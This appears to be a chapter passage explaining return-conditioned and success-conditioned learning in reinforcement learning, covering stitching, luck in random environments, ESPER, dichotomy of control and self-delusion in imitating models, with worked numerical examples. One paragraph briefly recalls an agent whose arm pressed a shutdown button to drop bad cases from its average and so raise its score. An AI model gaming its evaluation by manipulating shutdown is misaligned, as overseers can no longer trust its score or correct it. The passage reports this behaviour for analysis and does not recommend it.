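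The transformer was not essential. In *RvS*, short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) got competitive results from an ordinary two-layer network. Performance depended on the network's size and on whether it was conditioned on a reward or on a goal, such as a place to reach. The method was comparatively weak when the records came from random behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents it as a way for robots to learn from imperfect demonstrations.

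### Reweighting the records

Suppose a network has learned its records perfectly. Let β be the behaviour policy, so that β(a | s) is how often the agents in the records took action a in situation s, and let g be the return. The network gives each action the probability it had among the recorded cases with that situation and that return. By Bayes' rule, this is

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

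The policy therefore starts from the action frequencies in its training data, then raises the probability of actions that made the requested return more likely than usual and lowers the probability of actions that made it less likely.

An example in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows how small the adjustment can be. One option succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and the agents in the records chose each half the time. Conditioning on success gives the better option a probability of 0.5 · 0.505 / 0.5 = 0.505. The success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible improvement. With enough data, an optimizer would choose the better option every time. If the agents had chosen the worse option 90% of the time, the new policy would still choose it 89.8% of the time.

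The factor P(g | s, a) depends on what the old agents did after taking action a. An action that opened up a great opportunity gets little credit if the old agents usually wasted that opportunity.

### When the policy delivers what people ask for

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when the method can be trusted to find a good policy. In their setting, an episode lasts H steps and each step pays between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed H. Let f(s) be the return that people request in situation s, s₁ the starting situation, and J(π_f) the average return that the policy π_f achieves with those requests. Their Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

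1. Return coverage: from every starting situation, at least a fraction α of the behaviour policy's episodes achieve exactly the requested return.
2. Near-determinism: every action has a standard result and a standard reward, and the chance of anything else happening is at most ε.
3. Consistency: the request falls by the amount of each reward the agent receives.

The theorem states that, with unlimited data,

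E[f(s₁)] − J(π_f) ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H².

The left side is the average shortfall between the requested return and what the policy achieves. For example, if H is 10, ε is 0.0001 and α is 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.0001 · 102 · 100, or about 1 point out of a possible 10. If only one episode in 10,000 achieves the requested return, the limit rises to about 100 points, which guarantees nothing because only 10 are possible.

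When nothing is left to chance after the start, ε is zero and the policy achieves exactly what people request. To see why, multiply the reweighting factors for all the actions in an episode. The numerator at each step cancels the denominator at the next, leaving

P(actions | π_f) = P(actions | β) · [1 if they achieve the request, 0 if not] / P(request achieved | β).

The new policy follows only sequences of actions that achieve the requested return. If people request the best achievable return and the behaviour policy sometimes achieves it, the new policy is guaranteed to be optimal. However, people have to know the best achievable return before they can request it.

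Chance events weaken the guarantee because some recorded episodes achieved the requested return through an unusual result that the policy can't reproduce. If such a result has probability ε, it could account for up to ε/α of the episodes that achieved that return, where α is the fraction of all episodes that did. The H² arises because an error could happen at any of the H steps and lose up to H points. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022), a paper on failures in random environments, points out that earlier tests of learning from fixed records had mostly used environments with little or no randomness.

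### Good episodes that nobody recorded

Even in a deterministic environment, return coverage can require an enormous number of episodes. In an example by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, an agent chooses between a good path and a bad one. Each step on which the agent takes the right action pays 1 on the good path and 0.5 on the bad one, and any other action ends the payments. The agents in the recorded episodes chose each path half the time, but took the right action only 10% of the time on the good path and 50% of the time on the bad one.

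To collect at least 5, an agent needs five right actions on the good path, and the probability of that is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. On the bad path it needs ten, and the probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. The records therefore contain about 98 times as many such episodes on the bad path as on the good one, and a policy that imitates these episodes will usually take the bad path.

The good path becomes the better choice only if people request a return above H/2, which the bad path cannot reach. But the probability of an episode with such a high return is at most 10^(−H/2), or one in ten billion if H is 20.

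Dynamic programming, the family of methods that estimate values, doesn't require data from a complete good episode. It can learn from a few visits that the right action on the good path gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent continue, then calculate the value of doing this many times. Return-conditioned methods can't do this calculation because they use only the total reward for each episode.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulation where a point moved around a plane with a goal in the middle. They trained return-conditioned policies on random walks that drifted towards the top right. In one version, each step inside a ring around the goal subtracted 1 from the total reward, so even walks that reached the goal usually ended with a negative total. The policies trained on these walks never learned to achieve a positive return. They did well when the reward rose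 gradually as the point got closer to the goal, although IQL, a method based on dynamic programming, did better.

Another difficulty is stitching, which means combining the good parts of different episodes. Suppose one group of episodes starts at A and never earns anything. Half of them reach a junction, where they always turn the wrong way. Another group starts at B, reaches the same junction, turns the right way and earns 1. An agent starting at A should go to the junction and turn the right way, but no recorded episode from A does this.

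If people request a return of 1 at A, the policy has no examples to copy. If they request 0, it goes to the junction half the time and, because the request is still 0, turns the wrong way there. Dynamic programming would learn from the second group that the junction is worth 1, and so would value going there from A.

Memory can make this worse. A decision transformer takes the whole history as input, and no episode that came from A ever turned the right way. In a simulation with two groups of episodes like these, the simpler RvS network did nearly as well as dynamic programming, while the decision transformer failed completely. RvS also failed when a third group was added that set off from the start in a useless direction. It had succeeded earlier by following the most common behavior, not the requested return. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still calls stitching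 "the central limitation" of decision transformers and covers variants designed to address it.

These problems also affected results on standard benchmarks. Dynamic programming usually did much better than return conditioning on mazes that required stitching. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, the return-conditioned methods beat one of the two dynamic programming methods, which was unstable with only 25 human demonstrations. Dynamic programming recovered when given 5,000 demonstrations from an expert. Return conditioning therefore seems best suited to small sets of fairly good records.

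### Averaging over goals

A request can also name a goal, such as a place to reach. The trainer labels each episode with a goal that the agent achieved, even if it was trying to do something else. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) showed that retraining an agent on these labels combines two steps. The first averages the actions the agent took in each situation, whatever its goal was at the time. The second shifts this average towards actions that achieved the requested goal. The result is at least as good as the average, but it can be worse than the policy the agent already had for that goal.

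Their main example has a single decision, a continuous range of actions and two equally common goals. One round of retraining lowers returns by about 13%. A version with only two actions gives the same drop. Suppose a robot on bumpy ground has to kick a ball left or right on request. The ball goes in the direction of the kick 60% of the time and in the opposite direction 40% of the time. The robot always kicks in the requested direction, so it succeeds 60% of the time, which is the best it can do.

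Half the pooled kicks are left kicks. Among the balls that went left, 60% came from left kicks and 40% from right kicks. The retrained robot copies those proportions when asked for left, so it succeeds 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 52% of the time, a relative fall of 13% from 60%. Another round of retraining doesn't help, because half the pooled kicks are still left kicks. In other examples, performance gets worse with every round.

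More data or a bigger network can't solve this, since the loss occurs even when the network learns the pooled records perfectly. The loss arises when goals call for different actions in the same situation. The averaging step has no effect if different goals take the agent to different places, and pooling the data may even help if the goals call for similar actions.

Eysenbach and colleagues remedy this by training a second network on the pooled actions, without goal labels, to learn the average policy. They then multiply the agent's old policy for each goal by the ratio of the retrained policy to the average one, and rescale the result. This keeps the improvement and removes the averaging. The kicking robot, for example, would keep kicking in the requested direction.

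The remedy raised the median result by only 3% on an existing set of benchmark tasks. The median improvement was 149% when the team made some actions much more common in the data, and 62% when they restricted the range of goals. The original benchmarks had fairly balanced data, which may have hidden the problem. If a user cares about only one goal, a simpler solution is for the agent to collect all its new data while pursuing that goal, so there are no other policies to average in.

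### A cautious improvement

With a single goal, each episode either succeeds or fails, and the new policy copies the actions from the successes. Russo calls this success conditioning. Language-model developers do much the same when they retrain a model on its own successful answers. Let π₀ be the old policy, V(s) its chance of success from situation s, and Q(s, a) its chance of success if it first takes action a. The reweighting formula becomes

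π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s).

Nothing in this formula looks like a search for the best policy, but Russo proved that π₊ is the exact solution to an optimization problem. The problem is to choose the policy whose actions most improve the chance of success, assuming that the agent goes back to its old policy after each action, while staying within a certain distance of the old policy. For each situation, the distance is the chi-squared divergence,

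χ² = Σ π₀(a | s) · (π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) − 1)²,

where the sum runs over actions. The overall distance gives more weight to situations that are common in successful episodes.

The data determine the maximum distance through a quantity that Russo calls action-influence, whereas in similar methods engineers choose it. Action-influence is the variance of Q(s, a) over the old policy's actions, divided by V(s)². It is large if the old policy often varied its actions and the choice strongly affected success, and zero if the old policy always took the same action.

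The proof rests on comparing each action's relative change in probability, π/π₀ − 1, with its relative advantage, Q/V − 1. For a given distance, the improvement is greatest when the changes are proportional to the advantages. Success conditioning makes each change equal to the corresponding advantage, so in every situation the relative improvement from changing one action, the distance moved and the action-influence are all the same number. In the example with success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, all three are 0.0001.

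An average of squares can't be negative, so exact success conditioning never lowers the chance of success from any situation, even in random environments. The earlier failures are consistent with this, because Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared the new policy with the best possible one, while Russo compares it with the old one. The 13% drop can't occur here because there is only one goal.

The improvement may still be tiny. Since Q can't exceed 1, no action's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/V. Suppose the old policy takes an action once in 10,000 times, and that action always succeeds while the others succeed half the time. One round of success conditioning raises its probability to only about 2 in 10,000.

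The chi-squared limit tightly restricts how much a policy can favor rare actions. A limit of 1 would let a policy raise the probability of a one-in-10,000 action to about 1%. A limit of 1 on the KL divergence from the old policy, which some other reinforcement learning methods use, would allow about 16%. Developers can tell when success conditioning has achieved little without running new episodes, because the new policy will be almost identical to the old one.

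### When success is a stand-in

The guarantee applies to whatever counts as success, which may not be what people want. Many tasks have a range of outcomes, so somebody has to decide which ones count as successes. If returns lie between 0 and 1, one way to keep the guarantee is to label each episode a success with probability equal to its return, so an episode with a return of 0.7 has a 70% chance of counting as a success. The chance of success then equals the average return, so improving one improves the other.

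In practice, developers often count every return above a cut-off as a success. Russo derived a formula for how this proxy compares with the random labels:

(true gain using the proxy) / (true gain using the true goal) = √(Ĩ / I) · correlation.

Here a gain is the average improvement in the true goal from changing one action, I is the action-influence for the true goal, and Ĩ is the action-influence for the proxy. The correlation measures whether the actions that help the proxy also help the true goal. A proxy can therefore work better than the true goal if it separates good actions from bad ones more sharply. If the correlation is negative, the proxy makes the policy worse.

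Russo illustrates this with 100 options that the old policy chooses equally often. One option reliably pays about 0.9. The other 99 pay 0.5 on average, but most of their payments are close to 0 or 1. The old policy averages 0.504, and conditioning on the random labels raises this to 0.507. Russo varied the exact shapes of the 99 distributions, but giving them all a typical shape shows the effect of the cut-off:

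| What counts as success | Reliable option succeeds | Each other option succeeds | New average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label based on the payment | 90% | 50% | 0.507 |
| Payment above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 0.512 |
| Payment above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.501 |

A cut-off of 0.8 picks out the reliable option better than the random labels do. A cut-off of 0.99 favours gambles, which lowers the average even though the policy becomes more likely to meet the cut-off.

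### Repeating the process

A cautious improvement may add up when repeated, with each new policy producing the next set of records. Brun and Sun (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, under mild conditions, this process approaches the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took. Štrupl and colleagues had already proved that an equivalent method converges, but did not establish how many rounds it takes before progress becomes fast.

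For a single decision, the probability of each action after k rounds is proportional to its original probability times its success rate to the power k. In Russo's example with two options, the odds in favour of the better one grow by a factor of 0.505 / 0.495, or about 1.02, in each round. Its probability reaches 99% after 230 rounds, and the remaining shortfall then shrinks tenfold about every 115 rounds. In general, Brun and Sun show that the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best result grows no faster than log(1/ε), where ε is now the permitted shortfall.

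For longer tasks in which later rewards count for less, the proven limit is 1/ε^p rounds, where ε is the permitted shortfall. The exponent p is at least 1 and can be very large, depending on the task. If p were 2, halving ε would quadruple the limit. These are worst-case limits, so typical tasks may need fewer rounds, but standard dynamic programming methods need only about log(1/ε). The proofs also assume that each round calculates the success rates exactly. With a finite number of episodes, a rare but valuable action might disappear from the records by chance, and the process could not recover it.

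Repetition also weakens the safety advantage that imitation has over optimization. In the earlier example of 100 schools, imitating the schools that averaged 80 meant excusing weak pupils half the time. Suppose 100 new schools follow that policy and, as before, reach 80 in 90% of cases when they excuse weak pupils and 10% when they don't. Imitating the successful ones now means excusing weak pupils 90% of the time, and a third round raises this to almost 99%. Russo's guarantee holds in every round because excusing weak pupils makes an average of 80 more likely, but no pupil learns more than before.

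## Success that came from luck, 2022

An episode can reach the requested return because the agent chose well or because it got lucky, and you can't tell which from the return alone. *You Can't Count on Luck* illustrates this with a single choice between three actions. One action always returns 1. Another returns 1 half the time and -6 the other half, for an average of -2.5. The third has random returns that average -5 and are never exactly 1. The agents in the records chose each action at random with equal probability.

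Suppose there are 600 recorded episodes, 200 for each action. The safe action paid 1 in all 200 of its episodes, and the better gamble paid 1 in 100 of its 200. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 copies those 300 episodes, so it gambles a third of the time. The gamble returns −2.5 on average, so the policy's average return is ⅓ · (−2.5) + ⅔ · 1, or about −0.17, although it could get 1 every time by playing safe. More data doesn't help, because 600 million episodes would contain the same proportions. The worse gamble sometimes pays an amount above 1 that no other action pays, and a policy conditioned on that amount would take this gamble every time and lose 5 on average.

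This is consistent with Russo's proof that success conditioning never lowers the chance of success. If success means a return of exactly 1, random choice succeeds half the time and the new policy succeeds five times in six. The average return also improves, from about −2.17 to −0.17. But the policy still loses 6 in one episode out of six, and the success rate doesn't reflect the size of that loss. Running the new policy and retraining it on its own successes would reduce the gambling to a fifth of the time, and repeating this would reduce it to a ninth. A decision transformer trained on a fixed dataset can't improve this way because it never gets new episodes.

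### The missing losses

Selecting the episodes with a return of 1 deletes the 100 gambles that lost. In the episodes that remain, the gamble pays 1 every time, so it looks as good as the safe action:

P(win | gamble) = ½, but P(win | gamble, return of 1) = 1.

In the remaining episodes, gamblers always win. A policy can copy their actions but, as Russo puts it, "cannot re-create the luck."

The algebra is the same as in managing the news, where the arm that pressed the shutdown button on tails removed the bad cases from an agent's average. The bad cases are missing here too, so the average over the cases that count is 1, while the true average is −2.5.

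The return-conditioned policy gambles because of an error of inference. The method treats actions that accompanied a return of 1 as if they would reliably produce it. The policy doesn't compare the actions, has no influence over which records count, and gains nothing by gambling, whereas the agent with the arm changes which cases count because doing so raises its score. The policy's error is easier to repair, because a better choice of condition can remove it and the policy isn't searching for a way around the repair.

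### The same optimism in control as inference

Control as inference, a family of methods that Sergey Levine reviewed in a 2018 tutorial, can lead to the same mistake. These methods treat the search for good actions as a probability problem. As Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, each step of an episode gets an imaginary label, "optimal", with probability e^(r/τ). The reward r is shifted so that it is never above zero, and the "temperature" τ determines how strongly the label favours high rewards. The method then assumes that every step got the label and calculates which actions the agent probably took.

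This applies to the safe action and the better gamble with τ set to 1 and 1 subtracted from every reward. A payment of 1 then always gets the label, while a loss of 6 gets it with probability e^(−7), or about one time in 1,100, so the safe action gets the label every time and the gamble about half the time. If the two actions were equally likely to begin with, the method gambles a third of the time, as the return-conditioned policy did. It also infers that 99.9% of the gambles that got the label were wins. Rawat explains that an agent that reasons this way implicitly assumes it can influence the environment's random events.

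Practical versions correct this by keeping the environment's true odds fixed and adjusting only the agent's choices. The gamble is then worth its real average of −2.5, and the probability of choosing it falls to

e^(−2.5) / (e^(−2.5) + e^1) ≈ 3%.

With the correction, lowering the temperature brings this probability closer to zero, rather than leaving it at about a third however low the temperature is. However, Russo points out that the corrected problem requires dynamic programming or repeated rounds of policy improvement, which return conditioning was meant to avoid.

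### When no request works

People can sometimes keep a policy from imitating lucky episodes by asking it for a lower return. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a certain return of 10 and a 1% chance of 100. A policy asked for 100, the highest return in the records, always takes the gamble and averages 1. It takes the certain 10 if people ask for 10 instead.

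Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a case in which no target return gives a good policy. Every episode returns either 1 or 0. A good action succeeds with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, but the agents in the records took the good action only a fraction ε of the time. Suppose ε is 0.01 and there are 10,000 episodes. The agents took the good action 100 times and the bad action 9,900 times, and each action succeeded 99 times. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore takes each action half the time and succeeds half the time, although always taking the good action would succeed 99% of the time. A policy conditioned on a return of 0 would almost always take the bad action.

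This environment is nearly deterministic, since each action has its usual result 99% of the time. But only about 2% of the recorded episodes succeeded, and half of those successes were flukes. Theorem 1 allows the achieved return to fall up to 0.525 below the requested return here, and the actual shortfall is 0.5. A method that compared the actions' success rates in the same records, 99 in 100 against 99 in 9,900, would choose the good action, but conditioning on success discards the failures needed for that comparison.

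### What a policy can reliably achieve

*You Can't Count on Luck* gives an exact condition for avoiding the problem. An outcome, z, can be any description of an episode, such as its return or the place where it ended. The policy copies the actions that accompanied z in the records, taking into account everything that has happened so far in the episode. According to Theorem 2.1, the policy achieves z every time if and only if, at each step,

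P(next state | history, action) = P(next state | history, action, z).

In other words, knowing the outcome must not change the prediction of what the environment will do next.

The proof calculates an episode's probability by multiplying the policy's chance of taking each action and the environment's chance of each response. The policy's chances match those in the recorded episodes that ended in z. If the condition holds, the environment's chances match too, so the policy reproduces exactly those episodes, which all end in z. Conversely, if the policy always reaches z, selecting the episodes that end in z removes nothing, so it can't change the environment's chances.

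A return of 1 fails this test in the gambling example, because conditioning on it raises the probability of winning the gamble from ½ to 1. "The agent took the safe action" passes, because it adds no information once the action is known. The requirement is similar to the independence that makes a coin toss harmless to condition on.

In a deterministic environment every outcome passes, because the history and the action determine what happens next. Russo gives the example of a language model writing text, where each word it chooses is added to the end. *You Can't Count on Luck* lists conversation, driving and navigating an unfamiliar place as tasks where chance matters.

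The first version of the theorem allowed policies that depend only on the current state. Yang and colleagues found a counterexample in which an agent chooses left or right twice. All four sequences are equally common in the records, and z covers "left, left" and "right, right". The environment is deterministic, so the condition holds. But a policy with no memory goes each way half the time at both steps, so half of its episodes mix left and right. The corrected theorem therefore requires a policy that uses the episode's full history.

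### Replacing the return with an average

The theorem is a reason to label episodes with something other than their returns. ESPER, the method introduced in *You Can't Count on Luck*, starts by training a network to sort the recorded episodes into clusters. Two other networks use each episode's cluster, one to predict the agent's actions and the other to predict how the environment responds. Training rewards the sorting network for clusters that help predict the actions and penalizes it for clusters that help predict the environment's responses.

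The best solution in the gambling example is one cluster for each action. If the sorting network separated winning gambles from losing ones, the cluster would reveal how each gamble turned out, and the penalty would rise. If it put every episode in the same cluster, the cluster would provide no information about the agent's actions.

ESPER then calculates the average return in each cluster, which gives −5, −2.5 and 1. It trains a policy in the usual way, but labels each episode with its cluster's average. The 100 winning gambles now have the label −2.5, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 always takes the safe action. In a deterministic environment, every episode can have its own cluster, and ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning.

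The team compared ESPER with a decision transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates the values of actions from fixed records and lowers its estimates for actions that the records rarely contain. Besides the gambling example, they used two games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to place a piece in the rightmost column when it should. An agent could win by playing perfectly, or by stacking four pieces in that column if the opponent failed to block them. Half the records came from an agent that usually played perfectly and half from one that always tried to stack the column. A win scored 1 and a loss −1.

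The other game was a shortened version of 2048, a puzzle in which players merge numbered tiles while new tiles appear at random. The agent scored 1 for making a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. The table shows the best average score for each method.

| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.2 or less | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

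The decision transformer's score of 0.8 in Connect Four in the paper's table is probably a misprint. The text gives the transformer's limit as 0.2, which corresponds to winning 60% of games, and a simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24.

ESPER also came much closer to the results people asked for. In Connect Four it could win or lose on request, and in the game 2048 its success rate could be set anywhere from 30% to 80%. Giving the decision transformer all 5 million recorded steps of 2048, instead of 5% of them, did not change its performance.

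These results support the theory well, although each comes from only three training runs. In the gambling example, the team also trained ESPER with several different settings, and the versions whose clusters revealed more about the environment's random events performed worse, as the theorem predicts. The method needs a reasonably good model of the environment, because a poor one can't detect when a cluster reveals luck. Training networks against each other can also be unstable, and it can produce different clusters from the same records.

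### Separating choices from chance

Yang and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses in ESPER. Its clusters exclude information about the next state but not about random rewards. Two clusters can also have the same average return but require very different actions, and a policy given only the average will mix those actions.

Their own method, called dichotomy of control, conditions on a summary of what happens later in the episode. One network compresses those events into a list of numbers, z, and the policy learns to predict actions from the history and z. At every step, training aims for

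MI(reward; z | history, action) = 0 and MI(next state; z | history, action) = 0.

Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. The summary can describe what the agent went on to do, but not how lucky it was.

Earlier methods limited the total amount of information in such a summary. Yang and colleagues explain that no setting of this limit works well. A strict limit removes information about the agent's choices, so the policy can't learn distinct ways of acting, while a loose limit lets through information about luck.

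A summary is a list of numbers, which people can't easily request, so another network learns V(z), the average return of recorded episodes with summary z. The program samples many summaries that are plausible from the starting situation and acts on the one with the highest V(z). Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting policy achieves V(z) on average, assuming that both kinds of mutual information are exactly zero, that the records match the environment, and that the networks learn perfectly. In practice, training only penalizes the mutual information, so some luck may remain in the summary.

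The method guarantees that people get the average return they were promised, but not that this return is the best possible. It doesn't solve the stitching problem. Like ESPER, it depends on estimates of average returns, so both methods bring back some value estimation.

Yang and colleagues tested dichotomy of control on choices like the one from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with ε between 0.1 and 0.5 and 1,000 recorded episodes. Return conditioning chose each action half the time, while dichotomy of control came close to the best possible result throughout. On FrozenLake, a small grid where an agent often slips sideways, dichotomy of control and the decision transformer did about equally well when 30% of the recorded actions were random. With 70% random actions, dichotomy of control still performed reasonably well, but the decision transformer was little better than plain imitation, which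 copies the recorded actions without conditioning on return. Dichotomy of control also generally beat the decision transformer on simulated robots with added noise, especially on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid. These tests didn't include ESPER, so they don't show which repair is better.

### Newer variants

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) cites studies from 2024 and 2025 which found that return-conditioned models often make too little use of the requested return, so their behaviour matches it poorly. A variant called RADT responds more strongly to the request, but needs an extra layer in every transformer block and much more computing power. Greater sensitivity wouldn't solve the problem of luck, because in the gambling example a model that perfectly follows a requested return of 1 gambles a third of the time.

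*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) presents CART, a decision transformer for competitive games with random events. CART also trains on relabelled episodes to make its estimates less sensitive to chance.

Randomness doesn't always cause much damage, as a pricing test by Rawat shows. A simulated shop had 20 periods to sell 30 perishable items, and chose one of ten prices in each period. Demand was random, and the records came from 500 episodes under a fairly good pricing policy. RvS, the simpler return-conditioned network, earned 97.0% of the best possible average. Plain imitation earned 96.8%, the decision transformer 96.3% and CQL 92.6%. Rawat writes that both return-conditioned methods beat imitation, but the decision transformer did slightly worse. Asking for a high return made almost no difference, because copying the records was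 already close to the best policy.

When 90% of the recorded prices came from a nearly random policy, both return-conditioned methods fell to 86%. CQL stayed near 92%, and imitation stayed at 95% or above because it could still pick out the most common price in each situation. Rawat attributes the drop to a shortage of good examples to copy. Luck may also have contributed, because high earnings under random prices depend more on high demand, but the test doesn't separate the two explanations.

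## Models that take their own actions as evidence, 2021 to 2024

Policies that imitate success can fail even when the environment is deterministic. One cause is that the records leave out something the people in them knew. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an expert stock trader who can tell whether a price is about to rise or fall. The expert buys before every rise and sells before every fall, so every trade makes a profit. A model learns from records of the trades and profits, but not of what the expert knew. If rises and falls are equally common, the model correctly predicts that the expert will buy half the time and will profit whether buying or selling.

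Now suppose the model does the trading, by doing whatever it predicts the expert would do. It buys at random half the time, and makes a profit on only half its trades. But it still predicts a profit with certainty, because in the records a purchase always meant that the price was about to rise:

P(profit | buy) = 1, but P(profit | do(buy)) = ½.

A model that treats its own purchase as evidence about the world makes the same mistake as someone who moves a barometer needle by hand and then reads it to learn about the weather. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analysed this mistake in *Shaking the foundations* and called it self-delusion.

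The delusion does little harm in a single trade, because no trader without the expert's knowledge could be right more than half the time. It does more harm when the model can learn. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice between five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time, and the others pay out 25% of the time. An expert who knows the best machine picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator doesn't know which machine is best, so its first choice is random.

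Suppose it tries machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely on a bad machine as on the best one, which counts against machine 3. But the imitator also counts its own choice as evidence, and the expert is six times as likely to pick a given machine if it is the best. The odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, therefore change by a factor of

(0.6 / 0.1) · (0.25 / 0.75) = 2.

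Losing made the imitator more confident in machine 3. In one run, it chose that machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although machine 1 was the best. Two of the three imitators settled on a wrong machine.

The proposed fix treats the model's past actions as interventions and only its observations as evidence. This removes the factor of six, so a loss cuts the odds for machine 3 to a third. All three imitators that did this ended up mostly choosing the best machine.

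Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested a similar game over longer runs. In one setting, the ordinary imitator repeated its first random choice and was right only one time in five after 2,000 steps. Small changes in how reliable the expert or the feedback was could determine whether it recovered. It recovered more often when the expert made more mistakes, probably because a careless expert's choice is weaker evidence about the best machine. Learners that trained on the results of their own actions matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

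Asking for a high return can cause the same delusion. If high returns in the records came mostly from easy tasks, a model conditioned on a high return infers that its current task is easy. Ortega and colleagues point out that the request is somebody's choice, so it provides no evidence about the task.

### Why more records don't help

The repair is simple in a formula but hard to apply to a trained network. The network learns only what usually follows what and never calculates the factor of six separately, so nobody can delete it. Ortega and colleagues propose training with an expert who knows the hidden fact. At each step, the learner predicts the expert's action and then takes its own. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and training makes that action more likely in future. The episode continues from the learner's action, so the learner is also trained on what the expert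 would do after choices the expert didn't make.

Old records can't replace the expert, however many there are. If the learner chooses machine 3 where the recorded expert chose machine 1, the rest of that record no longer applies, and another record that starts with machine 3 probably comes from a game in which machine 3 was the best.

Douglas and colleagues show that retraining the model on its own attempts also removes the delusion, without an expert, as long as the new records include the real outcomes. Half of the stock-trading model's purchases lose money, so a model retrained on them learns to assign a 50% probability to a profit. Ortega and colleagues warn that without such correction, retraining a language model on its own text would only confirm its delusions.

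Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of ten switches were the same in every game, while those of the other five changed at random. They trained a small transformer on games played by experts who knew the whole code, so it learned to expect the lock to open once it had flipped the last switches. The gap between this expectation and the true chance of success was 1.386, the same as for someone certain of an event with a one-in-four chance. Retraining on the model's own attempts, with failures labelled as failures, reduced the gap to 0.177.

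The model opened the lock in 16.3% of games before retraining and 17.1% afterwards, compared with 0.05% for a model that had learned from random play alone. Flipping each of the five unknown switches once, in turn, covers six of their 32 combinations and would open the lock at a similar rate, about 19%. The improvement may have been small because the retrained model learned to expect failure but not to keep trying.

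### Language models and hidden answers

The people who write a language model's training text know things that the text doesn't show. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". A person who wrote that name would probably have known it was right, so the model treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper. If the guess is wrong, the model may repeat the mistake. The effect should be small if the model can work out the hidden fact from what it observes. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of methods that train language models with hidden information, reaches much the same conclusion.

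*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested how much weight an agent gives to its own reasoning. The researchers interrupted an agent that was choosing moves on a grid and added to its reasoning the claim that a second look showed another move to be correct. The agent had observed nothing new, but it switched to that move every time when it had given its original choice a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. This shows that text in an agent's reasoning can act as evidence even when no observation supports it. However, the researchers wrote the claim and presented it as the result of a fresh look at the grid, so the test doesn't measure how often agents mislead themselves.

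Fine-tuning a language model on answers written using information it can't see can sharply lower its performance. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 800 correct answers to mathematics problems. Its score on AIME24, a competition test, fell only slightly, from 54.8 to 51.0, when the model that wrote the answers had not seen the solutions, but fell to 20.2 when that model had the full solutions.

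In a comparison on 100 problems, answers written by a model that could see the solution used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about nine times per answer, compared with more than 180 times without the solution, and were about a seventh as long. A model trained on these answers copies the confidence of a writer who already knew the solution, although learning to write less may also lower its score. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, without showing it the solution, raised its score slightly.

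Training a model on its own attempts can still make it worse if the feedback comes from a teacher given the solution. In that setup, the AIME24 score fell by about 40%. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) helps explain the drop by proving that, under one common training method, the best a student can do is match the teacher's average response over all the hidden information the teacher might have. A teacher that always has the answer rarely demonstrates how to check a doubtful one, so the average of its responses gives the student little to learn from. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) tries to avoid this by instructing the teacher to give general advice that doesn't directly use the hidden information.

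Hidden answers could also make models overconfident. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use software tools by imitating a copy of itself that had extra information, such as expert demonstrations. The trained model reported an average confidence of 99.6% but was right 67.6% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy barely changed, from 32.4 points before training to 32.0 after, although Zhang and colleagues write that this training makes overconfidence worse. The training did make confidence less informative, as the chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 9%. When the team instead trained the model to report its own measured success rate, its average confidence came within one point of its accuracy.

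### Expecting a weaker player

A policy can also be based on a wrong assumption about who will make its later moves. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence and illustrate it with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Playing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next, and any other sequence loses.

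Suppose a model learns from players who choose every card at random. After a first diamond, such a player wins only if the next two cards are also diamonds, which happens a quarter of the time. After a first heart, the player wins half the time. If people condition the model on winning, it plays a diamond first with probability

P(diamond | win) = (½ · ¼) / (½ · ¼ + ½ · ½) = 1/3.

If the conditioned model played a diamond first, it would play two more and win for certain, because every winning game that started with a diamond continued that way. It still avoids opening with a diamond, the better card, because the players in its records usually failed to follow it up.

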